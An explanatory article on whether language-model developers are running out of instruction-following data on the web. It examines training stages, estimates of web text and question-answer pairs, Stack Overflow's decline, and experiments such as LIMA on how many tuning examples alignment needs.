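# Running out of instruction-following data on the web, and what it would mean for aligning language models

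## What instruction-following data is, and what the claim says

Instruction-following data consists of requests paired with responses that show how to meet them. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, train on this data to turn a program that only continues text into one that does what its users ask. Since 2023, well-known figures in the industry have warned that AI companies are running out of human-written text to train on. According to a narrower version of this warning, developers have already trained on most of the usable instruction-following examples on the public web, so further gains in alignment will have to come from reusing the examples they already hold.

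The two versions of the claim concern different stages of training, and developers use data in very different ways and amounts at each stage. The versions are easy to confuse because people use the words "data" and "running out" for both.

### One example in three stages of training

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) illustrates training with a small example pair, in which the request is "Square this number. 2." and the response is "The result is 4."

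Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The developer feeds the model ordinary text, and at every position the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make the actual next token more probable. If the pair appeared on a web page, the model would learn to predict every token in it, including "number" after "Square this" and "4" after "The result is". Nobody has to label anything, so developers can use billions or trillions of tokens. The drawback is that the model learns to continue documents. If asked to summarise an article in three sentences, it will likely write more of the article, as Xiao and Zhu point out. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, introduce instruction tuning by describing similar failures from early work with GPT.

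Instruction tuning continues the training of the pretrained model on pairs like this one, with one change. The model still reads the whole sequence, but the loss (the number that training tries to push down) counts only the tokens of the response. Write *x* for the request and *y* for a response of *n* tokens. The training procedure then maximises

$$\log \Pr(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \Pr(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

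over all the pairs in the data set, where $y_{<i}$ is the part of the response that comes before token *i*. The loss is the negative of this sum. Suppose the model gives "4" a probability of 0.25 after "The result is". That token adds about 1.39 to the loss (using natural logarithms), and once training has raised the probability to 0.9 it adds about 0.11. "Square", "this" and "number" add nothing at any point.

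This convention has exceptions. *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, a paper from the 2024 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, tested counting the request's tokens too, on 21 benchmarks. The models improved in many settings, and they improved most when long requests were paired with brief responses or the training set was small. The paper attributes this to less overfitting. Under the usual rule, though, everything the model learns to produce comes from the response. A web page with a good question and a bad answer is therefore poor instruction-following data, and a page with a question and no answer is not instruction-following data at all.

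Instruction tuning uses far less data than pretraining. According to Xiao and Zhu, developers can tune a model with tens or hundreds of thousands of examples, sometimes fewer. Larger collections exist, such as FLAN, which has 15 million examples compiled from 1,836 language tasks, but even these are small compared with a pretraining corpus.

In reinforcement learning, the model gets a request without a response, writes its own attempt, and receives a score for it. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, described the usual procedure in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. In his description, the model may take thousands of steps to produce a solution, and a grader's score for that solution becomes the training signal for every step. For the squaring example, a short program could check whether the answer is 4, so "Two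 squared is 4" would earn the same reward as "The result is 4". Training with this kind of check is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. No program can check a letter of condolence this way, so developers collect people's judgements of different responses, train a second model (a reward model) to predict those judgements, and use its predictions as the scores.

Reinforcement learning needs requests and a way to grade answers, but it doesn't need a stock of finished responses. Anyone who argues that developers are running out of paired examples has to account for this.

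### What "alignment" covers here

Xiao and Zhu define alignment as guiding language models to behave in line with human values and goals. They want a model to follow instructions accurately and to be truthful, unbiased and harmless. Their usual example is a user who asks how to build a weapon, a request that a well-aligned model should decline. They treat AI safety as a closely related but broader concept that includes whether systems stay robust, secure and controllable under misuse and attack.

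This is a modest sense of the word. Many safety researchers use "alignment" for harder questions, such as whether a system might pursue aims its developers never intended, whether it behaves the same way when nobody is watching, and whether people could still correct it once it outperformed them. We can't answer these questions by measuring how well a model follows instructions. An argument about the supply of instruction-following data therefore applies only to helpfulness, honesty and keeping within limits.

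Alignment in this sense leaves out knowledge and skill. A model that starts obeying "answer in one word" has become better aligned, whereas learning to square larger numbers correctly is a gain in capability. Benchmarks often blur the two. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025), a thesis, criticises existing tests for grading the quality of a response without checking whether it meets the constraints in the request. The thesis introduces FollowBench, a test that starts from a plain instruction and adds one constraint at each level of difficulty to show where a model starts to fail to follow them. Testing thirteen popular models exposed weaknesses in instruction following. Much of the research on scarce training data measures mathematics or coding instead, and those results may not carry over to instruction following.

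Some of what people want from an aligned model is also hard to express as example pairs. Xiao and Zhu mention tone, style and subjective quality, which is partly why they recommend training on human preferences after instruction tuning.

### The claim as an argument

Laid out in steps, the claim runs like this:

1. The public web holds a limited stock of usable instruction-following data.
2. Developers have already used most of that stock.
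3. Alignment gains require more such data.
4. No other source can replace it.
5. Therefore further alignment gains must come from reusing the examples that exist.

The conclusion depends on all four premises, which the following sections examine in turn. Someone could accept that the web is finite and thoroughly mined and still reject the conclusion, either because a few thousand good examples are enough or because models, users and paid experts can supply new ones.

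"Stock" means the data that exists at a given date. It excludes the flow of new questions and answers that people post each month. "Reuse" could mean repetition, where a model trains on the same unchanged examples for several passes, or rewriting an example or a document into a new pair. These may have quite different effects.

Xiao and Zhu describe several ways of building tuning data, and only one starts from ready-made pairs on the internet, by collecting questions and answers from question-and-answer sites. In another, annotators write a template such as "Translate the text from English to Chinese" and fill it from an existing academic data set, so one template yields an example for every sentence pair in the set. In a third, ordinary users type in their own requests, and annotators write the answers or correct a model's drafts. In a fourth, a model writes the requests too.

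### Who has said that the data has run out

The best-known statements are about human text in general. In January 2025 Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, told an interviewer that "the cumulative sum of human knowledge has been exhausted in AI training", and that this had happened "basically last year". *Elon Musk says AI has already gobbled up all human-produced data* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports this remark and one from 2023 by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who also expected his company to run out of content. Both saw synthetic data, meaning text that models write, as a further source, although Musk worried about telling real answers from hallucinated ones. In TRT World's *Musk says all human knowledge for AI training already 'exhausted'*, Andrew Duncan of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, was more doubtful and warned of diminishing returns from feeding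 models synthetic material.

Sutskever's "peak data" talk at NeurIPS in December 2024 made a more specific claim, about pretraining data. He argued that computing power keeps growing while the data does not, because there is "but one internet". He likened pretraining data to a fossil fuel and, according to Computing's *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist*, said that "now we've run out". He also named ways forward, which The Decoder lists as AI agents, synthetic data and more computation when a model answers. He came closest to the reuse conclusion when he said, according to a news report that Low (2024) reposted, that existing data can still take AI development further.

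Eleven months later he had switched to the future tense. "At some point though, pre-training will run out of data," he told Patel, and he mentioned signs that Google had found a way to get more out of pretraining for its Gemini models. People choose their words loosely in interviews, but the shift suggests that these remarks are impressions of a trend, not measurements of how much data is left. Projections such as Epoch AI's do attempt to measure this, and Fortune (2024) reported that they put the exhaustion of public text somewhere between 2026 and 2032. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data*, a direct reply to Musk and Sutskever, rejects the framing altogether.

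None of this is about instruction-following data, and applying it to that data is less safe than it looks. Suppose a company has pretrained on the entire public web. Its model has then trained once on every answer on every advice forum, as ordinary text, with every token counting toward the loss. The company may not have also used those pages as request-and-response pairs, and since tuning sets are so small, it probably never has for most of them. "Used" in the second premise could mean either thing, and the premise is far more plausible if it means pretraining.

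Lee Sung-yeop, a professor of intellectual property strategy at Korea University, came closer to the claim in January 2026. He told the business daily 아시아경제, in *더 배울 것 없는 AI, 인간 필요 없어질까* ("AI with nothing left to learn: will humans become unnecessary?"), that language models have been through most of the public data on the web. He said they now need data with difficult logical structure and careful labels of human value judgements, and that the cost of producing and checking it is rising exponentially. This is close to the first three premises, but Lee describes new data as expensive, whereas the claim is that there is none to be had.

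Researchers who work on instruction tuning have complained for years about other kinds of shortage. *Self-Instruct* (December 2022) called dependence on human-written instructions a bottleneck because people had mostly annotated existing language-processing tasks, which are narrower than what users ask for. Its remedy was to have a model write new instructions. *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit* (2025) comes closest to the conclusion about reuse. It observes that good instructions are harder to collect than good responses, so developers commonly take instructions from existing sets and generate new responses to them. Requests from FLAN, ShareGPT, and the mathematics sets GSM8K and MATH appear repeatedly in later collections. But the paper is describing a practice that saves effort, and it does not argue that no other instructions are left.

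The strong form of the claim, with all five steps, does not seem to come from a single source. It is best read as a combination of the general warnings about pretraining text, the old complaint that human annotation is expensive, and the common practice of reusing instructions.

### Quantity, quality and coverage

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of data shortage, a division its author credits to Herbie Bradley. A shortage of quantity is a lack of more data like the data one already has. A shortage of quality is a lack of data that teaches the same skills at a higher standard. A shortage of coverage is a lack of data showing knowledge or skills missing from the existing set. The essay is mainly about whether such shortages would halt a runaway acceleration of AI research. It judges that limited quantity and quality already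 somewhat reduce the gains from scaling up pretraining, but makes no such estimate for instruction tuning.

All of these shortages occur in instruction-following data. *Towards Alignment-Centric Paradigm* (2025), a survey, rates hand-written instructions highly but finds that teams can rarely produce more than tens of thousands of them. A team that has 20,000 and wants 200,000 more has a quantity problem because of the price of labour, regardless of how much data is left on the web.

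*BC Protocol* (2026) opens with a "data bottleneck in LLM alignment" and treats it as a problem of quality, which depends on who writes the examples and under what cognitive conditions. It proposes drawing the examples from structured dialogues between two experts. These examples are chains of thought, the written reasoning steps that precede an answer, so much of what the paper calls "alignment" is really skill.

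Coverage has received the most engineering work. *Aligning Instruction Tuning with Pre-training* (2025) compares existing instruction sets with the pretraining corpus, finds the kinds of text they underrepresent, and rewrites documents of those kinds as new instruction-response pairs. *Scaling Towards the Information Boundary of Instruction Sets* (2025) labels instructions by topic and skill, looks for gaps and for tasks where a model does badly, and generates examples for both. Training on the resulting set of over 1.5 million instructions improved instruction following on benchmarks, but the method increased complexity as well as coverage, so the improvement can't be attributed to coverage alone.

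People usually state the claim in terms of quantity, saying that a limited number of examples exist and developers have used them. Training on the same examples again can't fix a shortage of coverage, because it adds no new kinds of request. Collecting more examples might not fix it either. A developer could collect another million programming questions from the web and still have no example of how to refuse a dangerous request in Tamil.

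## How much instruction-following data the web holds, and how much has been used

The first two premises are that the web's stock of examples is limited and that most of it has been used. Whether they are true depends on what counts as "usable" and "used", and people who repeat the claim rarely specify either.

Here, an example is readily available if anyone can open the page without an account, the site lets crawlers (programs that download pages automatically) fetch it, the law allows training on it, and the response is good enough to imitate. Many pages meet only some of these conditions. For example, an excellent advice column on a newspaper's website isn't readily available if the publisher blocks AI crawlers.

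A developer can "use" a web page in three senses. It can pretrain on the page, convert it into a pair for instruction tuning, or, in the weakest sense, only crawl it and store a copy. Developers filter crawled pages heavily before pretraining, which keeps many of them out of the training data.

### Five hard cases

Developers have probably crawled and pretrained on any given answer on a programming forum, but as part of a page that also contains usernames, vote counts and wrong answers. To turn the page into instruction-following data, someone has to pick the best answer, attach it to its question, and check that the question makes sense by itself, which many questions on the web don't. *WebFAQ 2.0* (Dinzinger, Topi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Will it be painful?", which means little unless the reader knows that the page belongs to a podiatry clinic.

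A how-to article contains a response but no request, although a title like "How to descale a kettle" needs hardly any editing to become one. If such articles count toward the stock of instruction-following data, encyclopedia entries might count too, since a developer can write an instruction for almost any document. The stock is then no longer a fixed number of instruction-response pairs.

A textbook exercise and its solution already form an instruction-response pair, but they may be unsuitable for training because the book is under copyright or the printed solution is just "x = 7". A model tuned on such solutions learns to give answers without explanation.

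A bug report is a request and the code change that fixes it is the response, but the two are on separate pages. A model developer can crawl and pretrain on both pages without ever putting them side by side in the training data. That uses the text of both, but someone still has to join them to make an instruction-response pair.

A chatbot transcript pasted into a blog post needs no conversion, but a model wrote the response. Training on it is therefore distillation (training one model on the outputs of another), and the transcript doesn't add to the stock of human-written answers. The chatbot's terms of use may also forbid training on it. Such responses also go out of date. When the Allen Institute for AI assembled tuning data for its open models in *Olmo 3* (2025), it replaced older responses from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones from GPT-4.1.

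### Epoch AI's estimate of the stock of text

The best-known estimate is for pretraining text. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) at the research institute Epoch AI originally predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. They rewrote the paper in 2024 with a different method and a later date. In a summary of the new version, they estimate the effective stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024).

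Villalobos and colleagues estimate that Google's index holds 250 billion pages, with a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1,200 billion. An average page in Common Crawl, a free archive of crawled web pages, holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and one token takes up about 4 bytes. These central values imply roughly 440 trillion tokens of text in the index. The paper's simulation, which draws each quantity from a range, gives 510 trillion.

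The paper then adjusts this stock for quality and repetition. Much web text is junk, and the paper concludes from other groups' filtering experiments that developers can use between 10% and 40% of it, after removing duplicates, without much loss of performance. Models still learn something from a second or third epoch on the same text, and the paper treats this as multiplying the stock by up to five. For example, a fifth of 510 trillion tokens, counted three times, is about 300 trillion. The headline figure therefore already includes reuse, and the number of different usable tokens is well below it.

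On the demand side, the largest data sets in 2024 held around 10 trillion tokens, and data sets had been growing by a factor of about 2.4 each year. The paper extends this trend and averages it with a second projection based on computing power. Training takes about 6 operations for every parameter and every token, so a model with *N* parameters and *D* tokens needs $C = 6ND$ operations. If the developer uses *r* tokens per parameter, then $N = D/r$ and

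$$D = \sqrt{\frac{r\,C}{6}}$$

For a given amount of computing, performance is best when *r*, the number of training tokens per parameter, is about 20. At that ratio, a training run of $5 \times 10^{28}$ operations needs about 400 trillion tokens, which is roughly the point at which the paper projects that demand for data will equal the stock. Its median estimate for when this will happen is 2028, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032.

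Many developers don't train at the best *r*. With the same training compute, a smaller model trained on more text performs slightly worse but takes less computing to run, so companies with many users "overtrain" on purpose. Overtraining by a factor of five means using five times as many tokens per parameter, which by the formula takes $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.2, times as much data for the same training compute. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that this brings full use of the data forward to 2027, and that overtraining by a factor of 100 would have brought it forward to 2025. They estimate that the larger of Meta's first two Llama 3 models was overtrained by a factor of ten.

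Epoch AI's page still carried these figures in May 2026, and no later revision seems to have appeared. The number of web pages is the least certain input, with an upper estimate twelve times the lower one. This uncertainty affects the projected run-out date less than one might expect, because demand grows so quickly. Pablo Villalobos told Nature in December 2024 that a stock ten times larger would last only about three years longer.

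Epoch AI defines "full use" as a single training run on as much text as the whole effective stock. Even in this sense of "used", which refers to pretraining, its central estimate is that the stock has yet to run out.

### Why a stock of text is not a stock of instructions

This calculation counts text whether or not it contains a request or a response. The quality filter keeps text that makes a model better at predicting text, so a well-written match report adds its thousand tokens to the stock even though it contains no request. The allowance for repetition also comes from pretraining experiments and may not hold for instruction tuning.

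The two stocks also differ greatly in size. For *CCQA*, Huber, Aghajanyan and colleagues (2021) extracted about 130 million question-and-answer pairs from the web. Questions averaged 43 words and answers 57. At Epoch AI's rate of 0.8 words per token, the whole collection comes to about 16 billion tokens, or 0.003% of the 510 trillion on the indexed web. Developers could use up the pairs while leaving nearly all the text unused, so a forecast of when one stock will run out can't be applied to the other.

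### An inventory of pairs on the web

Some question-and-answer pairs are easy to count because website owners label them. To help search engines, they mark questions and their answers with invisible tags from a shared vocabulary called schema.org. Huber and colleagues at Meta searched 13 snapshots of Common Crawl from May 2020 to May 2021 for these tags. Of the 130 million pairs they found, 55 million were unique, including 24 million in English. The largest source, with about 8% of the collection, was Stack Exchange, the network of question-and-answer sites that includes the programming site Stack Overflow. The next largest were travel sites.

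They also had people read a random sample of 400 pairs. In 82% of them, the readers judged that the text could be an answer to the question, but they didn't check whether it was correct. This is a weak test for data that is supposed to teach honesty.

Even counts of unique pairs overstate how varied these collections are. In *MFAQ*, De Bruyn, Lotfi and colleagues (2021) gathered 155 million question-answer pairs from FAQ pages. They noticed that TripAdvisor's hotel pages typically include the same question about an airport shuttle, with only the hotel's name changed. So they grouped pages whose three-token sequences overlapped by more than 75% and kept one page from each group, which cut 24 million pages to 1 million and 155 million pairs to about 6 million.

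The newer collections are larger. *WebFAQ* (Dinzinger, Caspari and colleagues, 2025) reported 96 million question-answer pairs in 75 languages, and a year later *WebFAQ 2.0* reported 198 million in more than 100. This doubling is poor evidence that the web is growing. For the second version, the team crawled pages directly instead of using another project's published extracts, and stopped removing near-duplicates because they found it hard to set a threshold. If removing near-duplicates shrank the second version as much as it shrank MFAQ, about 8 million pairs would be left. That is a crude guess, since the WebFAQ and MFAQ teams collected their pages differently, but it suggests how much the count depends on this step.

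The subject matter is also narrow. According to Dinzinger and colleagues, 59% of the pairs in *WebFAQ 2.0* are about travel and hospitality, and another 19% are about products and commercial services. An automatic classifier labelled about 20 million pairs, or 10%, as questions asking for instructions, which is the closest thing to a count of how-to material. It labelled only 107,626 as debate. The team considers these labels preliminary because language models, rather than human annotators, produced the classifier's training data. Still, it's clear enough that a hotel's answer about check-in times won't teach a model how to handle a dangerous request or one with four constraints.

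Stack Overflow has longer and more varied answers, though mostly about code. It had over 24 million questions by August 2026, according to 新浪科技's *Stack Overflow快死了！新提问竟比内测时还少* ("Stack Overflow is dying! It now gets fewer new questions than in its private beta", 2026). The company's own figure of "over 83 million questions asked and answered", reported in Techzine's *What does the drought at Stack Overflow teach us?*, probably counts questions and answers together.

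| Source | Count | Caveat |
|---|---|---|
| CCQA (2021) | 130 million pairs, 55 million unique (Huber and colleagues) | Meta released the extraction code and not the data |
| MFAQ (2021) | 155 million pairs, about 6 million after removing near-duplicate pages (De Bruyn and colleagues) | Chinese, Hindi, Arabic and Japanese are missing |
| WebFAQ (2025) | 96 million pairs (Dinzinger and colleagues) | About a third concern travel |
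| WebFAQ 2.0 (2026) | 198 million pairs (Dinzinger and colleagues) | Includes near-duplicates |
| Stack Overflow | Over 24 million questions (新浪科技) | Counts questions, whether or not they have a good answer |
| FLAN | 15 million examples from 1,836 tasks | Academic tasks in templates, unlike most users' requests |

Adding these rows up would count some pairs more than once, because the first four collections overlap and the first also contains pages from Stack Exchange. Together, the rows suggest that the web holds at least tens of millions of distinct pairs, most of them about booking a room, buying a product or fixing a program.

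### What the tuning sets contain

Open instruction-tuning sets are much smaller than this, and people wrote little of their content. *MAmmoTH2* (Yue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) lists ten earlier sets, eight of which have fewer than 400,000 pairs. The two largest, with 1.4 million and 1.8 million pairs, both started from the same two collections of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH, and language models wrote the new material.

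The best-known open set of human conversations is OpenAssistant, which has 161,443 messages. Volunteers wrote both the requests and the replies. *A Survey of LLM Prompt Datasets* (2025) took only the user messages, kept the English ones, and removed duplicates and messages of unsuitable length, which left 22,079 requests. The same filtering removed few of the model-written prompts in Self-Instruct, leaving 81,673 from 82,612 records.

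Recent sets combine these sources. The instruction-tuning data in *Olmo 3*, called Dolci Instruct, takes requests from WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT, and adds new requests for science, tool use and precise instruction following. In the experiments that determined the mixture, the team started from 100,000 examples derived from the data for its previous model, OLMo 2. OLMo 2 had used a version of the mixture from Tulu 3, the institute's earlier tuning project. Because one team's sets can draw heavily on earlier ones, counting each release as new data would overstate the total.

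*Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) gives a detailed breakdown of Dolci's preference data, which is used in a later stage of training and pairs each request with a better and a worse response. The breakdown implies a total of about 260,000 pairs. About 30,000 come from chat collections such as WildChat, where people typed the requests, and fewer than 500 come from OpenAssistant.

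| Set | Size | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 22,079 different English requests (*A Survey of LLM Prompt Datasets*) | Volunteers wrote requests and replies |
| Self-Instruct | 82,612 records (*A Survey of LLM Prompt Datasets*) | GPT-3 wrote requests and responses |
| OpenMathInstruct | 1.8 million pairs (Yue and colleagues) | The Mixtral model, starting from two human-written collections |
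| Dolci Instruct, preference data | About 260,000 pairs (*Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models*) | A mixture, with about 30,000 requests from chat collections |

Companies that keep their data private may have far more. Yue and colleagues say Meta built Llama 3 Instruct with 10 million human-annotated examples, although "annotated" could include rating responses as well as writing them. Meta paid for that work, so those examples were never part of the data available on the web.

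There is some direct evidence of developers using up a source, though it involves data sets that someone had already curated. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) is a benchmark for methods that try to tell whether a model trained on a given text. Building it required similar text that the model had never seen, so it records which sources of OLMo 2's preference data still had unused text. The developers had used the entire source of one subset of 65,792 instruction-following requests, but only part of the source of another 10,794, which came from WildChat. They had reused a further 117,025 requests from instruction tuning, and it's impossible to say whether any of those sources were used up, because the requests come from many sources and carry no record of which. Even this much evidence is available only because the laboratory publishes its data. For companies that don't, outsiders can't check the second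 premise in the sense that matters for instruction tuning.

### Mining the web for pairs that earlier sets had missed

Yue and colleagues searched the web for exercises with solutions in mathematics, science and other school subjects. If developers had already converted most of the web's instruction-response pairs into training data, this search should have found few new ones.

To find the right pages among billions, they first trained a small, fast classifier to distinguish 100,000 exam problems from educational websites from 100,000 random Common Crawl documents. The classifier recalled 100 billion tokens of text from the crawl. They grouped this text by website, dropped every site with 1,000 documents or fewer, and used GPT-3.5 to pick the sites likely to contain instruction data, which left about 50,000 of the remaining 600,000. They then used documents from those sites to train a better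 classifier, which recalled 40 billion tokens. After they used GPT-4 to filter the sites again, 18 million documents remained.

After advertisements and menus were stripped out, an open-weight language model, Qwen-72B, copied out any question and answer it found in each document and returned nothing if there was none. Only 30% of the documents contained a pair, even though the search had aimed at such documents. The model extracted about 5 million pairs.

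Many of the answers gave a result without any explanation, so in the last step Qwen-72B and a second model, Mixtral, reformatted the pairs and filled in the missing reasoning. The text is therefore no longer purely human. The final set, WebInstruct, has 10 million pairs. The number appears to have doubled because both models' versions were kept, in which case there are closer to 5 million distinct exercises. Annotators compared 50 refined pairs with the originals and found that 78% had improved, but that the model had introduced a hallucination in 10%. A sample of 50 is too small to estimate that rate precisely, but if it held across the set, a million pairs would contain invented material.

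Five million is still several times the size of any earlier set that the paper lists, and it came from one kind of page. The search excluded small sites and could only recognise material that resembled exam questions. So for schoolwork, the second premise was false in 2024 if "used" means converted. The search doesn't show whether the premise is also false for advice, difficult conversations or refusals, because it didn't cover them.

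It also suggests that pretraining on a page doesn't use up its value as training data. In preliminary tests, training on the 18 million raw documents brought only limited gains. Training on the refined pairs raised the average score of Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, from 38.8 to 52.8 on seven reasoning benchmarks. Mistral hasn't disclosed the model's pretraining data, but it probably included some of these public pages. If so, the model probably learned something from the converted pages, with the missing explanations added, that it hadn't learned from the originals.

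These gains are in skill, and the nearest evidence on alignment comes from three chat benchmarks, which the team ran after adding more public instruction sets to the training. Their model based on Llama 3 8B did slightly worse than Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct on all three (for example, 18.5 against 22.9 on AlpacaEval 2.0). A larger model, based on Mixtral, clearly beat its official counterpart on two and fell just short on the third. Because the extra sets included chat data, neither result can be attributed to the mined exercises.

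### New questions and closed doors

So far this has been about the stock. The flow of new human answers has fallen sharply, at least on the site that supplied many of the best ones. KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) ("Stack Overflow below 1,000 questions a month") took these monthly counts from Stack Exchange's public database:

| Month | New questions on Stack Overflow |
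|---|---|
| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT appears) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

The database leaves out deleted questions, and moderators have had longer to delete old ones, so the true decline is probably steeper. Other counts differ slightly, and Techzine's *Stack Overflow in freefall* gives 3,862 questions for December 2025. At September's rate, Stack Overflow would gain fewer than 12,000 questions in a year, about 0.05% of what it already holds.

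Chatbots can't account for all of this decline, since the monthly figure had nearly halved before ChatGPT existed. Techzine reports that many users also blame hostile moderators. But the monthly figure fell by another 99% from November 2022 to September 2026, and programmers now ask AI assistants their questions inside their code editors. Those exchanges are also request-and-response pairs, but they accumulate in private logs.

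Stack Overflow's head of community argued in October 2026 that people who declare the site dead are confusing a change in how people reach knowledge with the disappearance of that knowledge, as Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) reports. This is a fair point about the existing stock of data, because the site's 24 million old questions are still there. But they don't help with a programming language that comes out next year. Elsewhere on the web, businesses keep publishing pages of frequently asked questions, and since November 2025 a European project, the Open Web Index, has released newly crawled ones every day. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that text on the web as a whole grows by between 0% and 10% a year.

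Meanwhile, site owners have been closing existing pages to crawlers. The Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group that audits AI data sets, examined the highest-quality and most heavily used web sources in three common pretraining collections. The share of these sources' tokens that was off limits to crawlers rose from less than 3% in 2023 to between 20% and 33% in 2024, according to Nature. Those figures are two years old and describe pretraining text in general, so the share for question-and-answer pages could be higher or lower.

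Such a block makes an example unavailable even if no one has used it. It also affects developers unequally. A company that crawled the page in 2022 still has its copy and can convert it into pairs if the law allows, but a university group starting today has to find an old archive or do without.

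## Whether alignment gains depend on the number of examples

The third premise is that alignment gains require more instruction-following data. If a few thousand well-chosen examples were enough, it would matter little how much of the web's data developers had already converted into examples. The belief that so few can be enough comes largely from one experiment from May 2023.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis and LIMA

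A pretrained model has seen forum answers, encyclopedia entries, exam papers and spam, and could continue a question in the style of any of them. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that tuning only teaches it which of these formats to use with people. If the hypothesis is right, a small set of examples should be enough, because a format takes less training to learn than a body of knowledge.

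"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" tested whether a small number of examples is enough, using 1,000. Stack Exchange supplied 400, the how-to site wikiHow 200, a Reddit forum for creative writing 150, and a collection of academic language tasks 50. The researchers wrote the other 200. They spread the Stack Exchange sample across its many sites, took the top-voted answers, and removed any that were too short or too long, used the first person, or referred to other answers. They then trained Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on the examples for several epochs.

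Crowd workers compared the resulting model, also called LIMA, with commercial chatbots on 300 new prompts. They judged its answer at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time, and at least as good as that of Google's Bard 58% of the time. They also tended to prefer it to the same base model trained on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 examples that a language model had written. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of examples, because Alpaca differs from LIMA's set in quality as well as size. LIMA's 1,000 careful examples could beat 52,000 worse ones even if adding more careful examples would improve the model further.

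In another experiment, the team varied only the number of examples. They trained 7-billion-parameter LLaMa models on increasingly large samples of filtered Stack Exchange answers and had ChatGPT grade the helpfulness of each model's responses from 1 to 6. The grade levelled off even though the data increased up to 16-fold. With the number of examples fixed at 2,000, however, removing the quality filter lowered the grade by half a point. Switching to wikiHow, where every request is a "how to" question, also lowered it significantly.

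This is direct evidence against the third premise, but only for one kind of data and one kind of gain. Every added example was another Stack Exchange answer, so the larger sets probably contained few new kinds of request. And a helpfulness grade doesn't measure whether a model keeps to a word limit or refuses dangerous requests. Zhou and colleagues concluded that variety in the prompts matters more than quantity alone. They also warned that LIMA was less robust than commercial products, and that an unlucky sample from the model or an adversarial prompt could often produce a weak answer.

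### Tuning without requests, or on poems alone

If tuning teaches only a format, it should work even with badly incomplete data. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024), Hewitt, Liu and colleagues trained on LIMA's responses without the requests. Ordinary instruction tuning raises the probability of a response given its request, $\Pr(y \mid x)$, while their version raised only $\Pr(y)$, the probability of the response when the request is left blank.

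They then compared this model with one tuned on the full pairs, using AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model picks the better of two responses. Equally good models would each win 50% of the time. The model that had never trained on a request won 43.3% of the time, while the untuned base model, Llama-2-7B, won 2.4%.

This seems to happen because the base model can already match answers to questions. In about 80% of cases, it gave the right response to a request a higher probability than a response to some other request, and instruction tuning didn't improve on that. But before tuning, it gives every well-formed answer a lower probability than some other continuation, such as more questions, and training on answers alone corrects this.

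In *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (An, Kim and Kim, 2024), human evaluators reached a similar verdict. They compared versions of Llama 3.1 8B tuned with and without the requests, using three data sets, and judged them tied in 72% to 82% of cases. In the rest, they mostly preferred the version tuned with the requests, often because the format of its responses suited the request better.

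Hewitt and colleagues also kept the requests but limited them to one narrow task. The table gives each model's win rate against Llama-2-7B tuned on LIMA's examples.

| Training data | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4% |
| 374 requests for Python code | 16.9% |
| 1,000 mathematics word problems | 23.7% |
| 571 poems | 22.9% |
| 1,000 recipes | 14.6% |
| 1,000 chess games | 2.1% |

When asked how the American states got their names, the model trained on poems answered in ordinary prose, but the one trained on chess replied with a chess game, as it did to almost every prompt. Three hand-written rules, applied to the base model without any training, reached 24.4%. The rules made the model increasingly likely to stop as its response went on, penalised repeated words, and changed the probabilities of 15 words by fixed amounts.

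It takes very little data to make a model answer a question instead of continuing it, and the data need not resemble what users ask. But a win rate of 23% means losing more than three times in four to a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on only about 1,000 examples. Instruction following at that level is too poor for anyone to release as a product.

The experiments also don't show that models can do without instruction-response pairs. Llama-2-7B may have seen instruction data in pretraining, so Hewitt and colleagues repeated their tests on an early OLMo model whose developers hadn't deliberately included any, and got similar results. But ordinary web text contains plenty of questions followed by answers, and An and colleagues suggest that models learn how answers relate to questions from pages such as Stack Exchange threads. If they're right, a model already gets part of a page's value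 as instruction-following data by pretraining on it, and a how-to article with no request attached is almost as useful as a complete pair.

### Skills that keep improving with more examples

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, objected that LIMA's evaluation relied on preferences between chatbot answers. They tuned Llama and Mistral models on between 100 and about 10,000 examples and used tests with definite answers, in mathematics, coding and questions that take several steps of lookup. Accuracy *P* rose with the number of examples *D* as a power law:

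$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

Under this rule, every doubling of the data multiplies accuracy by the same factor, $2^{1/b}$. If *b* were 10, the factor would be about 1.07, and a model at 40% would reach about 43% after one doubling. Each further gain takes more examples, but the gains don't stop over the range tested. The rule must fail eventually, because accuracy can't go past 100%. Larger models gained more from extra examples than smaller ones, which is some evidence against the idea that better pretraining makes tuning data unnecessary.

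GPT-4o sorted the wrong answers by type of mistake. Formatting errors had mostly disappeared after 100 examples, as the superficial alignment hypothesis predicts, while reasoning errors kept falling with more examples.

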